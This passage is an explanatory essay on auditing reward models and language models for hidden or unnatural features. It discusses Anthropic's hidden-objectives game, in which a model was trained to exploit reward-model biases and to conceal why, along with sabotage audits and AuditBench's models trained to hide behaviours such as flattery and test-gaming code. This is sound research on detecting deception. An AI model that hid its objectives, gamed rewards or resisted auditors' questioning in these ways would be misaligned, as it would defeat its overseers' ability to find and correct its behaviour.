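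Conflicts can also arise because a latent covers more than one feature. Suppose the friendly endings in the invented example have a good description, form a single region and appear in reward models built on three different bases, while the lists of films appear in only one. An overall verdict on the latent would hide this difference, so the auditor should separate the two groups and edit each one. If adding a list of films leaves the score unchanged, the latent combines a natural shortcut with something that doesn't affect the reward. If both edits raise the score by the same amount, and removing a single direction stops both effects, the reward model itself probably treats these unrelated answers as one category.

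## Checking the audit against known answers

An auditor who finds no unnatural category in an ordinary reward model can't tell whether the model has none or the method missed one. To measure how often a method misses them, researchers can plant a feature in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls this an auditing game. The reward model with the trigger word "SUDO", described earlier, also had a planted feature, but the researchers who studied it already knew the trigger, so their results don't show whether anyone else would have found it.

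The auditors should also receive some models with nothing planted, because otherwise a method that reports a problem in every model would get a perfect score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three language models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless controls. But the sample was small. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

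### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model rather than a reward model, and had to discover that it was trying to exploit mistakes it believed reward models make.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. They wrote synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models trained on human feedback share these biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later used the same documents to rebuild the target from Meta's Llama 3.3. The biases include these:

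- Recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it is out of place.
- Python code scores higher if variable names look like "userName", although Python programmers usually write "user_name".
- Answers about sports score higher if they ask which teams the user supports.
- Answers about health score lower if they advise seeing a doctor.
- Answers score extremely low if they admit that flaws in training might affect a language model's behaviour.

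Anthropic first continued the model's pretraining on text that included the documents, to teach it about all 52 biases. It then used examples of biased answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of the biases while hiding the reason. It left out the other five to test whether the behaviour would spread to them. The last bias in the list above also favours hiding the reason, since admitting it would score badly.

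Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had access to the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to draw out odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not uncover the objective.

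Every team with the weights also had the training data, so the four teams' results can't show which kind of access mattered more. Experiments after the audit suggest the data did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe previous work in which automated auditors could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by letting auditors search for incriminating documents.

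The 2025 study also tested ways around the model's training to conceal its biases. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a passage about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% did. Even the lower rate gives about a 70% chance of at least one revealing sample in 100 tries, although the auditor still has to recognise it. Neither technique worked on the replication after Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had trained it to resist questioning.

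### An arbitrary list with a common cause

The original model also acted on the five biases left out of its later training. The replication did too, after training on pairs of answers in which the better one exploited more biases. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained the model only on high-scoring answers, it learned the practised biases but acted on the held-out ones less often than before. They suspect that their filter let through examples where the answer could have acted on a held-out bias but didn't, which would have taught the model to avoid that bias.

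The model knew about all 52 biases from the documents. Practice on most of them seems to have strengthened a general habit of doing whatever reward models supposedly like. Nobody could have inferred the biases left out of practice from the others, since a preference for chocolate, for example, implies nothing about doctors.

A further test supports this explanation, at least for the original model. The researchers showed each model news articles, one of which described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the gap between how often the original model followed the two kinds of preference grew by 11 percentage points. In the replication, the gap grew only slightly, well within the margin of error.

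Whether the 52 biases form a natural category depends on what an auditor wants to predict. By the definition used here they don't, because knowing that an answer exploits one of them barely helps to predict its topic, accuracy or style. Reward models favour all 52, but that isn't evidence of a natural category, because it is the reason the biases are on the list.

But the same category would be very useful to someone who wants to predict the language model's behaviour. An auditor who learns why the model adds chocolate to a salad dressing can predict that it will also avoid recommending a doctor. Changing the model's belief about what reward models like might change all these habits together. The category therefore has a natural cause even though its content is unnatural. Dolphins similarly belong with fish for some purposes and with mammals for others.

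Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a latent that seems to reflect the common cause. They used an autoencoder trained on the original Llama model and examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One, latent 30277, was active where the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents and mentions of the Oxford study.

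An auditor who read only the chat examples might discard this latent as an inconsistent mixture and miss the simple explanation. But the researchers already knew the objective when they examined the latent, and say they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team. In the original Llama model, the latent responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. Removing the latent and checking whether all the biases weaken would be a stronger test of whether the biases share a mechanism.

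The game is less informative about categories that arise by accident. If a reward model learned to favour inaccurate recipes and reject accurate letters of complaint, no document would list the exceptions or give them a common name. The successful teams in 2025 showed that auditors can find a written explanation for an arbitrary list. The game did not test the harder task of finding such a list when it has no explanation.

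### Automated auditors and natural language autoencoders

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human teams with language-model agents that could start afresh many times. A single agent solved the hidden-objectives game only 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. These figures may be too high, since the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents.

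Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test a new way of reading activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers measure success by

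fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation was missing from the explanations.

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable, so the researchers first trained the two models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised drift during reinforcement learning.

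The researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder for the hidden-objectives model on generic text, without the synthetic documents. They gave different combinations of tools to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the target model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports.

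Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the main result. Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that mentioned "known reward model biases".

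If each run were independent, an auditor would need 15 to 19 runs with an NLA, or at least 76 without an NLA, for a 90% chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have to identify the correct report among the results, which may be difficult because the explanations often contain false details. Broad themes and claims that recur at several places in the text are more reliable than other specific claims.

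Several details limit what the result implies for reward models:

- The NLA started as a copy of the target, so it already had some knowledge of the Oxford documents. An explanation could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation.
- The layer mattered. An NLA just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not their common cause.
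- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped to connect a behaviour to its cause.
- When the agents could search only the pretraining data, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The NLA gave no benefit in that case.

NLAs are also likely to have trouble with categories that nobody can name. "Known reward model biases", by contrast, is an ordinary phrase, and the target had read many documents about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that models may hold some information that they can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. An accidental mixture of recipes and letters might be another example.

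### A benchmark with 56 models

A method can do well on one planted objective by luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers used two training methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the model not to confess it. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.3 for each combination, making 56 in total.

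An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
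| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each technique, which the agent rarely did itself. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of target, though they helped in particular cases. In one group of models, they raised detection of hostility to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the prompting techniques detected it in 15.

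A tool can also reveal useful evidence that the auditor fails to interpret. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the general problem. The autoencoder found a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench calls this a tool-to-agent gap. A test of an auditing method should therefore score the auditor's final answer as well as the quality of the evidence.

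The agents' success rate depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

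The benchmark allows up to nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty, so its scores reveal little about false positives. All 14 behaviours also have short descriptions in English. An auditor looking for unnatural categories needs a method that works without either advantage.

### Mistaking a finished answer for good reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) describe a false positive in detail in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They wanted to find latents that distinguish good reasoning from bad, and used rewards from reinforcement learning as labels. From a public collection of attempts at reasoning problems, they chose 1,000 with rewards of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with rewards of 0.5 or less, on a scale from −1 to 3. They ran these through Llama 3.1 and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the activations.

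To measure how well the latents separated the two groups, they used the silhouette score. If a is an attempt's average distance from others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An attempt with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8. A score near zero means the groups overlap. The average was only 0.005 when the researchers used all the latents. The score rose to 0.79 after they kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and used UMAP to place the attempts on a flat map.

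The researchers chose latents that separated good from bad reasoning in the same attempts shown on the map, so the clusters may look clearer than they should. Even if the labels were random, about 819 of 16,384 unrelated latents would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and a map made from those latents would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Choosing latents on one half of the attempts and measuring separation on the other half would avoid this problem.

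The researchers looked for simpler explanations by trying to predict the labels without activations. They trained a classifier on the words in each attempt, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Its AUC was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Another classifier reached an AUC of 0.70 using only the attempt's length, whether the attempt closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box.

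| Property | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 1,211 words | 453 words |
| Reasoning section closed | 100% | 83% |
| Final answer in a box | 99% | 69% |

Many of the low-reward attempts had not finished. A rule that calls every boxed attempt good would be right about 65% of the time without using any information about the reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues also tested an autoencoder trained on ordinary text. None of its latents passed their threshold for separating the groups, and a map of its 50 most different latents scored 0.02. They concluded that the original score of 0.79 came from fitting this set of attempts, which differed mainly in completeness.

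The evidence for a confound is strong, but completeness may not explain the whole difference. In the main comparison, the word classifier reached 0.84 with the full text and 0.83 without the words and symbols that mark a final answer. The three structural facts accounted for about 59% of the full classifier's improvement over guessing (0.20 out of 0.34), and their score varied widely between parts of the data. The remaining difference could come from reasoning, from the subject or difficulty of the problems, or from other words that also reflect completeness. The results also come from single training runs.

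An auditor could go further by comparing only finished attempts of similar length. About 990 of the good attempts and 690 of the bad ones have a boxed answer, so there would be plenty to compare. A latent that still separated good attempts from bad ones on new problems would be a better candidate for tracking reasoning. Completeness is a natural category, and developers may well want to reward it, but it would be a mistake to label a latent "good reasoning" when it responds to a box around the answer.

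### Comparing autoencoders with simpler methods

Nagilla and colleagues' word classifier needed no access to the network. Sparse autoencoders take enough compute that an auditor should ask whether a method that needs less would find the same thing.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations did better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder latents, including on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. Training the autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

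Peng, Movva and colleagues replied later that year in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argued that autoencoders are useful where nobody knows what to label. Harmful intent is a known concept, so researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe. But someone looking for an unnatural category usually doesn't know what to label.

The reply explains why DeepMind's result doesn't rule out autoencoders for this purpose, but the evidence that they are better at discovery is mixed. In the hidden-objectives game, which is a discovery task, autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help agents win. They found individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that united those habits. Riggs and Brinkmann's search of a reward model did find several unrequested features without labels. But no features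 had been planted in that model, so nobody knows how many the search missed or whether reading high-scoring answers would have found the same ones.

A fair comparison would give two groups of auditors the same reward model and the same number of hours. One group would have an autoencoder, and the other would have scores, preference data and a language model to write varied test answers. If the second group found every planted feature that the first did, the autoencoder would have added work without improving the audit. The comparison could include linear probes once either group had a candidate feature to label.

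### What finding nothing implies

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a reward model has an unnatural feature, and uses a method that finds such a feature with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

A null result from a weak method should change the auditor's estimate very little. If the probability starts at 50%, a null result lowers it to 30% when d is 0.58, the best overall rate in AuditBench, but only to 44% when d is 0.22, the average for the hardest group.

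The value of d may be lower for features that arise on their own than for planted ones. AuditBench notes that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while ordinary training might spread a behaviour more widely. People who plant a behaviour also usually start with a description of it, which makes the behaviour easier for another person or a language model to guess.

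In one respect, the published games may be harder than auditing a reward model. Their targets had been trained to hide their behaviour from questioners, whereas a reward model only returns a score and has had no comparable training. Auditors have also found biases that nobody planted. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that a reward model gave a higher score to an answer with extra spaces between its words. Such findings show that a method can work on real models, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody has a full list of the features to be found.

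Researchers could better test an audit for unnatural categories by planting one in a reward model. They could sort the answers in a preference dataset into 1,000 narrow topics, choose 50 topics at random, and reverse people's choices for pairs in those topics. They would then train the reward model on all the data from the beginning, so that the planted feature developed alongside the others. The 50 topics would have no common name or cause, but the researchers would know which answers belonged to them. Before running the audit, they would have to check that the reward model applied the reversals to new answers from those topics.

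Repeating this with fewer topics or fewer reversed pairs would show how small a feature has to be before auditors miss it. Some reward models should have no reversals, and others should have the same number scattered at random, to check that auditors don't mistake noise for a category. An auditor would need to find the planted category in 14 models out of 14 to be 95% confident of a detection rate above 80%. If an audit of a new reward model then found nothing, the auditor could reasonably doubt that the model had a feature of the same kind and size, but the model could still have smaller features or categories based on something other than topic.

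## Whether network features can be treated as natural kinds

Many attempts to find features assume that a network has a definite set of them, which a good enough method will uncover. This assumption includes both the claim that features are real parts of the network, whichever method a researcher uses to find them, and the claim that they match divisions in the world.

Either claim can be true without the other. The corrupted reward model described earlier did respond to the word "SUDO", and suppressing 200 latents undid most of its effect, but nobody would group prompts by that word for any other purpose. Answers about owls form a sensible group, though a reward model may have no feature for them.

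Researchers rarely state which claim they accept. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers by whether they treat a network's structures as discovered or constructed. Three treated them as constructions that depend on design and training, and none treated them as existing independently in nature. Because one person chose and classified the papers, this is weak evidence of what researchers in the field believe, and it provides no evidence about whether those beliefs are true of networks.

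### Three accounts of natural kinds

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes natural kinds as concepts that exist in the world independently of human goals and suit scientific inference especially well. The chemical elements are a standard example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of gold can expect the same result from the next, so "gold" is projectible in Goodman's sense, unlike "grue".

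Projectibility doesn't explain why a kind's properties go together. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Robins tend to share a colour, a song and a way of nesting because they interbreed and inherit these traits. A robin that can't sing is still a robin because it has the rest of the cluster.

Boyd's account suggests asking whether the mechanism that makes properties occur together will still operate on new answers. Long answers contain more examples and qualifications because these take words to express, and that will remain true on any topic. In a preference dataset, long answers may also be more accurate, but perhaps only because the better of two language models happened to write longer answers. Once training teaches a weaker model to write long answers, length will stop predicting accuracy.

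Other philosophers, such as John Dupré, argue that there are many legitimate ways to sort the same things and that the right one depends on the purpose, as in the earlier dolphin example. On this view, an auditor can ask only whether a feature is natural for a particular purpose, such as predicting which answers people would want.

### Features that split or go missing

Freiesleben counts part of a model as representing a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it takes away the concept's role in the model's predictions. These conditions are a reasonable test of the first claim because they concern only the network. The latents of sparse autoencoders are an unreliable list of such parts.

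One reason is feature splitting, in which a category that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how language models represent the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, they found a latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". Both are easy to understand, so this kind of splitting mainly changes how many features an auditor counts.

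A related problem, absorption, is more misleading. Another autoencoder had a latent that was active on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", although the language model could spell that word. A separate latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with s", but it was active strongly enough to contribute about as much of the probe's direction as the main latent normally does. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the language model's preference for the right letter, but not when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it. The language model therefore used the information that "short" starts with "s", but the autoencoder had included it in the latent for "short".

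The sparsity penalty causes this. Let the directions for "starts with s" and "short" be perpendicular, each with a length of 1.

- With one latent for each direction, the word "short" needs both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ.
- A single latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss if it merges the two directions and keeps the general latent inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of activations, occur only alongside another present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature became inactive whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the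 cases it should have covered.

An absorbed latent can look like an unnatural category. If a latent for apologies does not activate on apologies in recipes, the reward model may have learned an arbitrary exception, or the autoencoder may have merged apologies with something about recipes. An auditor can test this by adding an apology to several recipes. If the score changes as it does for other answers, the autoencoder produced the exception and the reward model treats apologies consistently.

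Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces them. First letters are a narrow test, though, and the rate may differ for the features that affect a reward.

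### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a network had a definite set of features and autoencoders found them, a large enough dictionary should contain them all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) said such a set would have to be unique, complete, and made of units that don't break down into smaller ones. They compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

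The researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If this improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs. For the dictionary that had the latent, the difference was 0.29.

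The researchers tested whether latents break down further by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in another dictionary. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the breakdown was far from complete, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

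Sparsity could again explain this. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue". If a reward model penalised everything blue, an auditor using this dictionary would find three latents that lower the score and would have to notice what they share.

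Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a definitive list of units exists. They recommend trying autoencoder dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This advice fits the view that kinds depend on purposes, but it is about autoencoders, and a network could have a definite set of features that autoencoders of every size divide up badly.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

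Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary to a latent in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia, a small language model, with about 32,000 latents in each dictionary, and 30% for Llama 3, with about 131,000.

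When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in no other. A network with more features than the dictionary has room for would not produce this result if each run simply found a random sample of them. If every run had a 42% chance of finding any given feature, the chance that eight other runs would all miss it would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Some features may be much harder to find than others, or many latents may not correspond to individual features at all.

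Some latents that appeared with only one seed were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on new examples. An auditor who trains only one autoencoder could therefore miss a feature that would have appeared with another seed.

More recent results are less pessimistic. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest were in between. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, which is a more lenient rule than Paulo and Belrose's.

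Removing a set of stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to allow for unstable latents being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable latents).

This is only partly reassuring for an auditor of a reward model, because a latent that hardly affects next-token prediction across ordinary text could still strongly affect the reward for a rare kind of answer. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison with reward scores before ignoring unstable latents.

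Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. Two perpendicular arrows can describe any position in a plane, but one training run might learn arrows that point east and north while another learns arrows that point north-east and north-west. None of the arrows match, even though both pairs describe the same plane. They tested this on artificial activations with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

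In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents from one run also described those from other runs well. But the region they share has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Some overlap between runs is therefore inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

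Changing the training method can make latents more stable but reconstruction less accurate. With a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the latents' total strength, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for one that kept the 64 largest latents. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A dictionary built from the most stable latents pooled across several runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a normal dictionary after brief further training.

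### Latents in random networks

A clear description of a latent may not show that the network learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomly weighted versions of them. A language model described a sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which words in other texts had activated the latents. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions.

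A random network can't have learned to recognise apologies or legal citations. But it gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to one particular word, which is easy to describe. When researchers gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the descriptions did little better than chance. Latents from random networks also tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if they had become more abstract.

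Heap and colleagues show that a good description is not enough evidence of a learned feature, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. Stability across seeds is better evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though the descriptions could still score highly.

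Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table compares the main results for these baselines with those of fully trained autoencoders.

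| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results are a serious warning about these measures, but the third version is less random than it sounds, because the decoder still had considerable room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

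Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly common ones. An arbitrary exception in a reward model is likely to concern a rare kind of answer, so an autoencoder could miss it while reconstructing the activations well.

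The first claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Networks contain some directions that meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, including the "starts with s" direction, which affected spelling even where the main latent was inactive. But no current dictionary reliably lists such directions, and there may be no unique list to find if some features occupy a plane or a larger region.

### Natural latents

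Even a complete and stable list of features could consist of categories that make sense only inside one network. The second claim therefore needs a reason to expect networks to divide the world where people do. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed one, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself favours certain summaries, because distant parts of it usually depend on one another only through a small amount of information. A wide range of learners should therefore arrive at the same summaries.

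Wentworth and David Lorell made this precise with natural latents. A latent here is a variable in a probability model and is unrelated to an autoencoder's units. A variable Λ is a natural latent of a system's parts X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Anyone can work out Λ from the parts even if one of them, whichever it is, is missing.

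In practice both conditions hold only approximately. For example, the parts could be 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. Once you know the bias, seeing one toss doesn't help you predict another. You can also estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from the tosses, and leaving one out barely changes the estimate. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent of the tosses.

The main result is that two learners who both use natural latents must use equivalent ones. The proof is short when there are two parts and the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Λ can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Suppose M is any other variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Given M, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent, but they are always equal. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so Λ is fixed once M is known. If M is also a natural latent, the same argument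 shows that Λ fixes M, so the two variables carry the same information.

The proof assumes that the learners agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the system into parts. It doesn't show that a natural latent exists in any particular case, or that training leads a network to use one.

The conditions also give an awkward result when applied to the text of an answer. If the parts are sentences, a reader can usually identify the language or the general topic with one sentence missing. But an answer can contain a single false sentence, and the others may give no hint of the mistake. Accuracy then fails the redundancy condition, although it is one of the categories developers most want a reward model to learn. The facts may well meet the condition if the parts are different, such as many independent reports of the same event.

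Redundancy alone also doesn't exclude arbitrary groupings. The feature "is a recipe or a letter of complaint" satisfies redundancy because either topic is easy to identify with a sentence missing. It fails mediation because, even when we know the text is one or the other, a sentence about flour makes another about an oven more likely. An auditor who uses natural latents as a criterion therefore has to test both conditions and justify the choice of parts.

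### Whether networks converge

As Culcu points out, if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, and even on images instead of text are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Researchers can look for convergence by giving two networks the same inputs and checking whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. If one network takes images and the other takes text, they compare pictures with their captions. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable networks tended to agree more. Older evidence comes from image classifiers. Freiesleben notes that their early layers closely resemble edge detectors that engineers had designed by hand.

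Two networks can share far more nearest neighbours than chance would predict and still differ on most of them. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours. Sharing 20% would be strong evidence of common structure, but eight in ten neighbours would still differ. Other similarity measures can rise with the number of dimensions even when the activations are unrelated, so comparisons of larger networks need a baseline with shuffled inputs.

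Whether networks appear to agree also depends on the inputs used to compare them. In a small and varied set of photographs, the nearest neighbours of a beagle are probably the other dogs, and almost any good network will agree. In a set with thousands of beagles, the nearest neighbours depend on details such as pose and lighting, and networks that agreed on the first set could disagree. An exception for accurate letters of complaint would be a similarly fine distinction, so broad agreement between networks is poor evidence that a reward model has no such exceptions.

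Networks may also agree because they learned from much the same internet text or from pictures that people chose to take. This would explain why they share human categories, but it wouldn't show that those categories exist independently of human interests. Sharing human categories may be enough for a reward model, which is meant to predict human judgements. But reward models built on Gemma and Llama still disagreed about "Love" and "Freedom" after training on the same preferences, so we can't assume that even recent language models will converge.

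### Predictive features that people can't see

The strongest evidence against a simple match between network features and human categories comes from images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) defined a feature f as useful if it correlates with the correct label. If the label y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, f is useful when the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the small change to each image that lowers y × f(x) the most.

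A feature can be very useful without being robust. For example, in a set of 10,000-pixel images, each pixel might be brighter by 0.02 on average in pictures of cats and darker by 0.02 in pictures of dogs. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a single pixel is almost no help in telling them apart. But adding up all the pixels and dividing by 100 gives a feature with an average of 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and still a standard deviation of 1. Its sign is right for about 98% of images. An opponent who darkens every pixel in the cat pictures by 0.04, a change too small to notice, moves their average from 2 to −2, so the sign is now wrong for about 98% of them.

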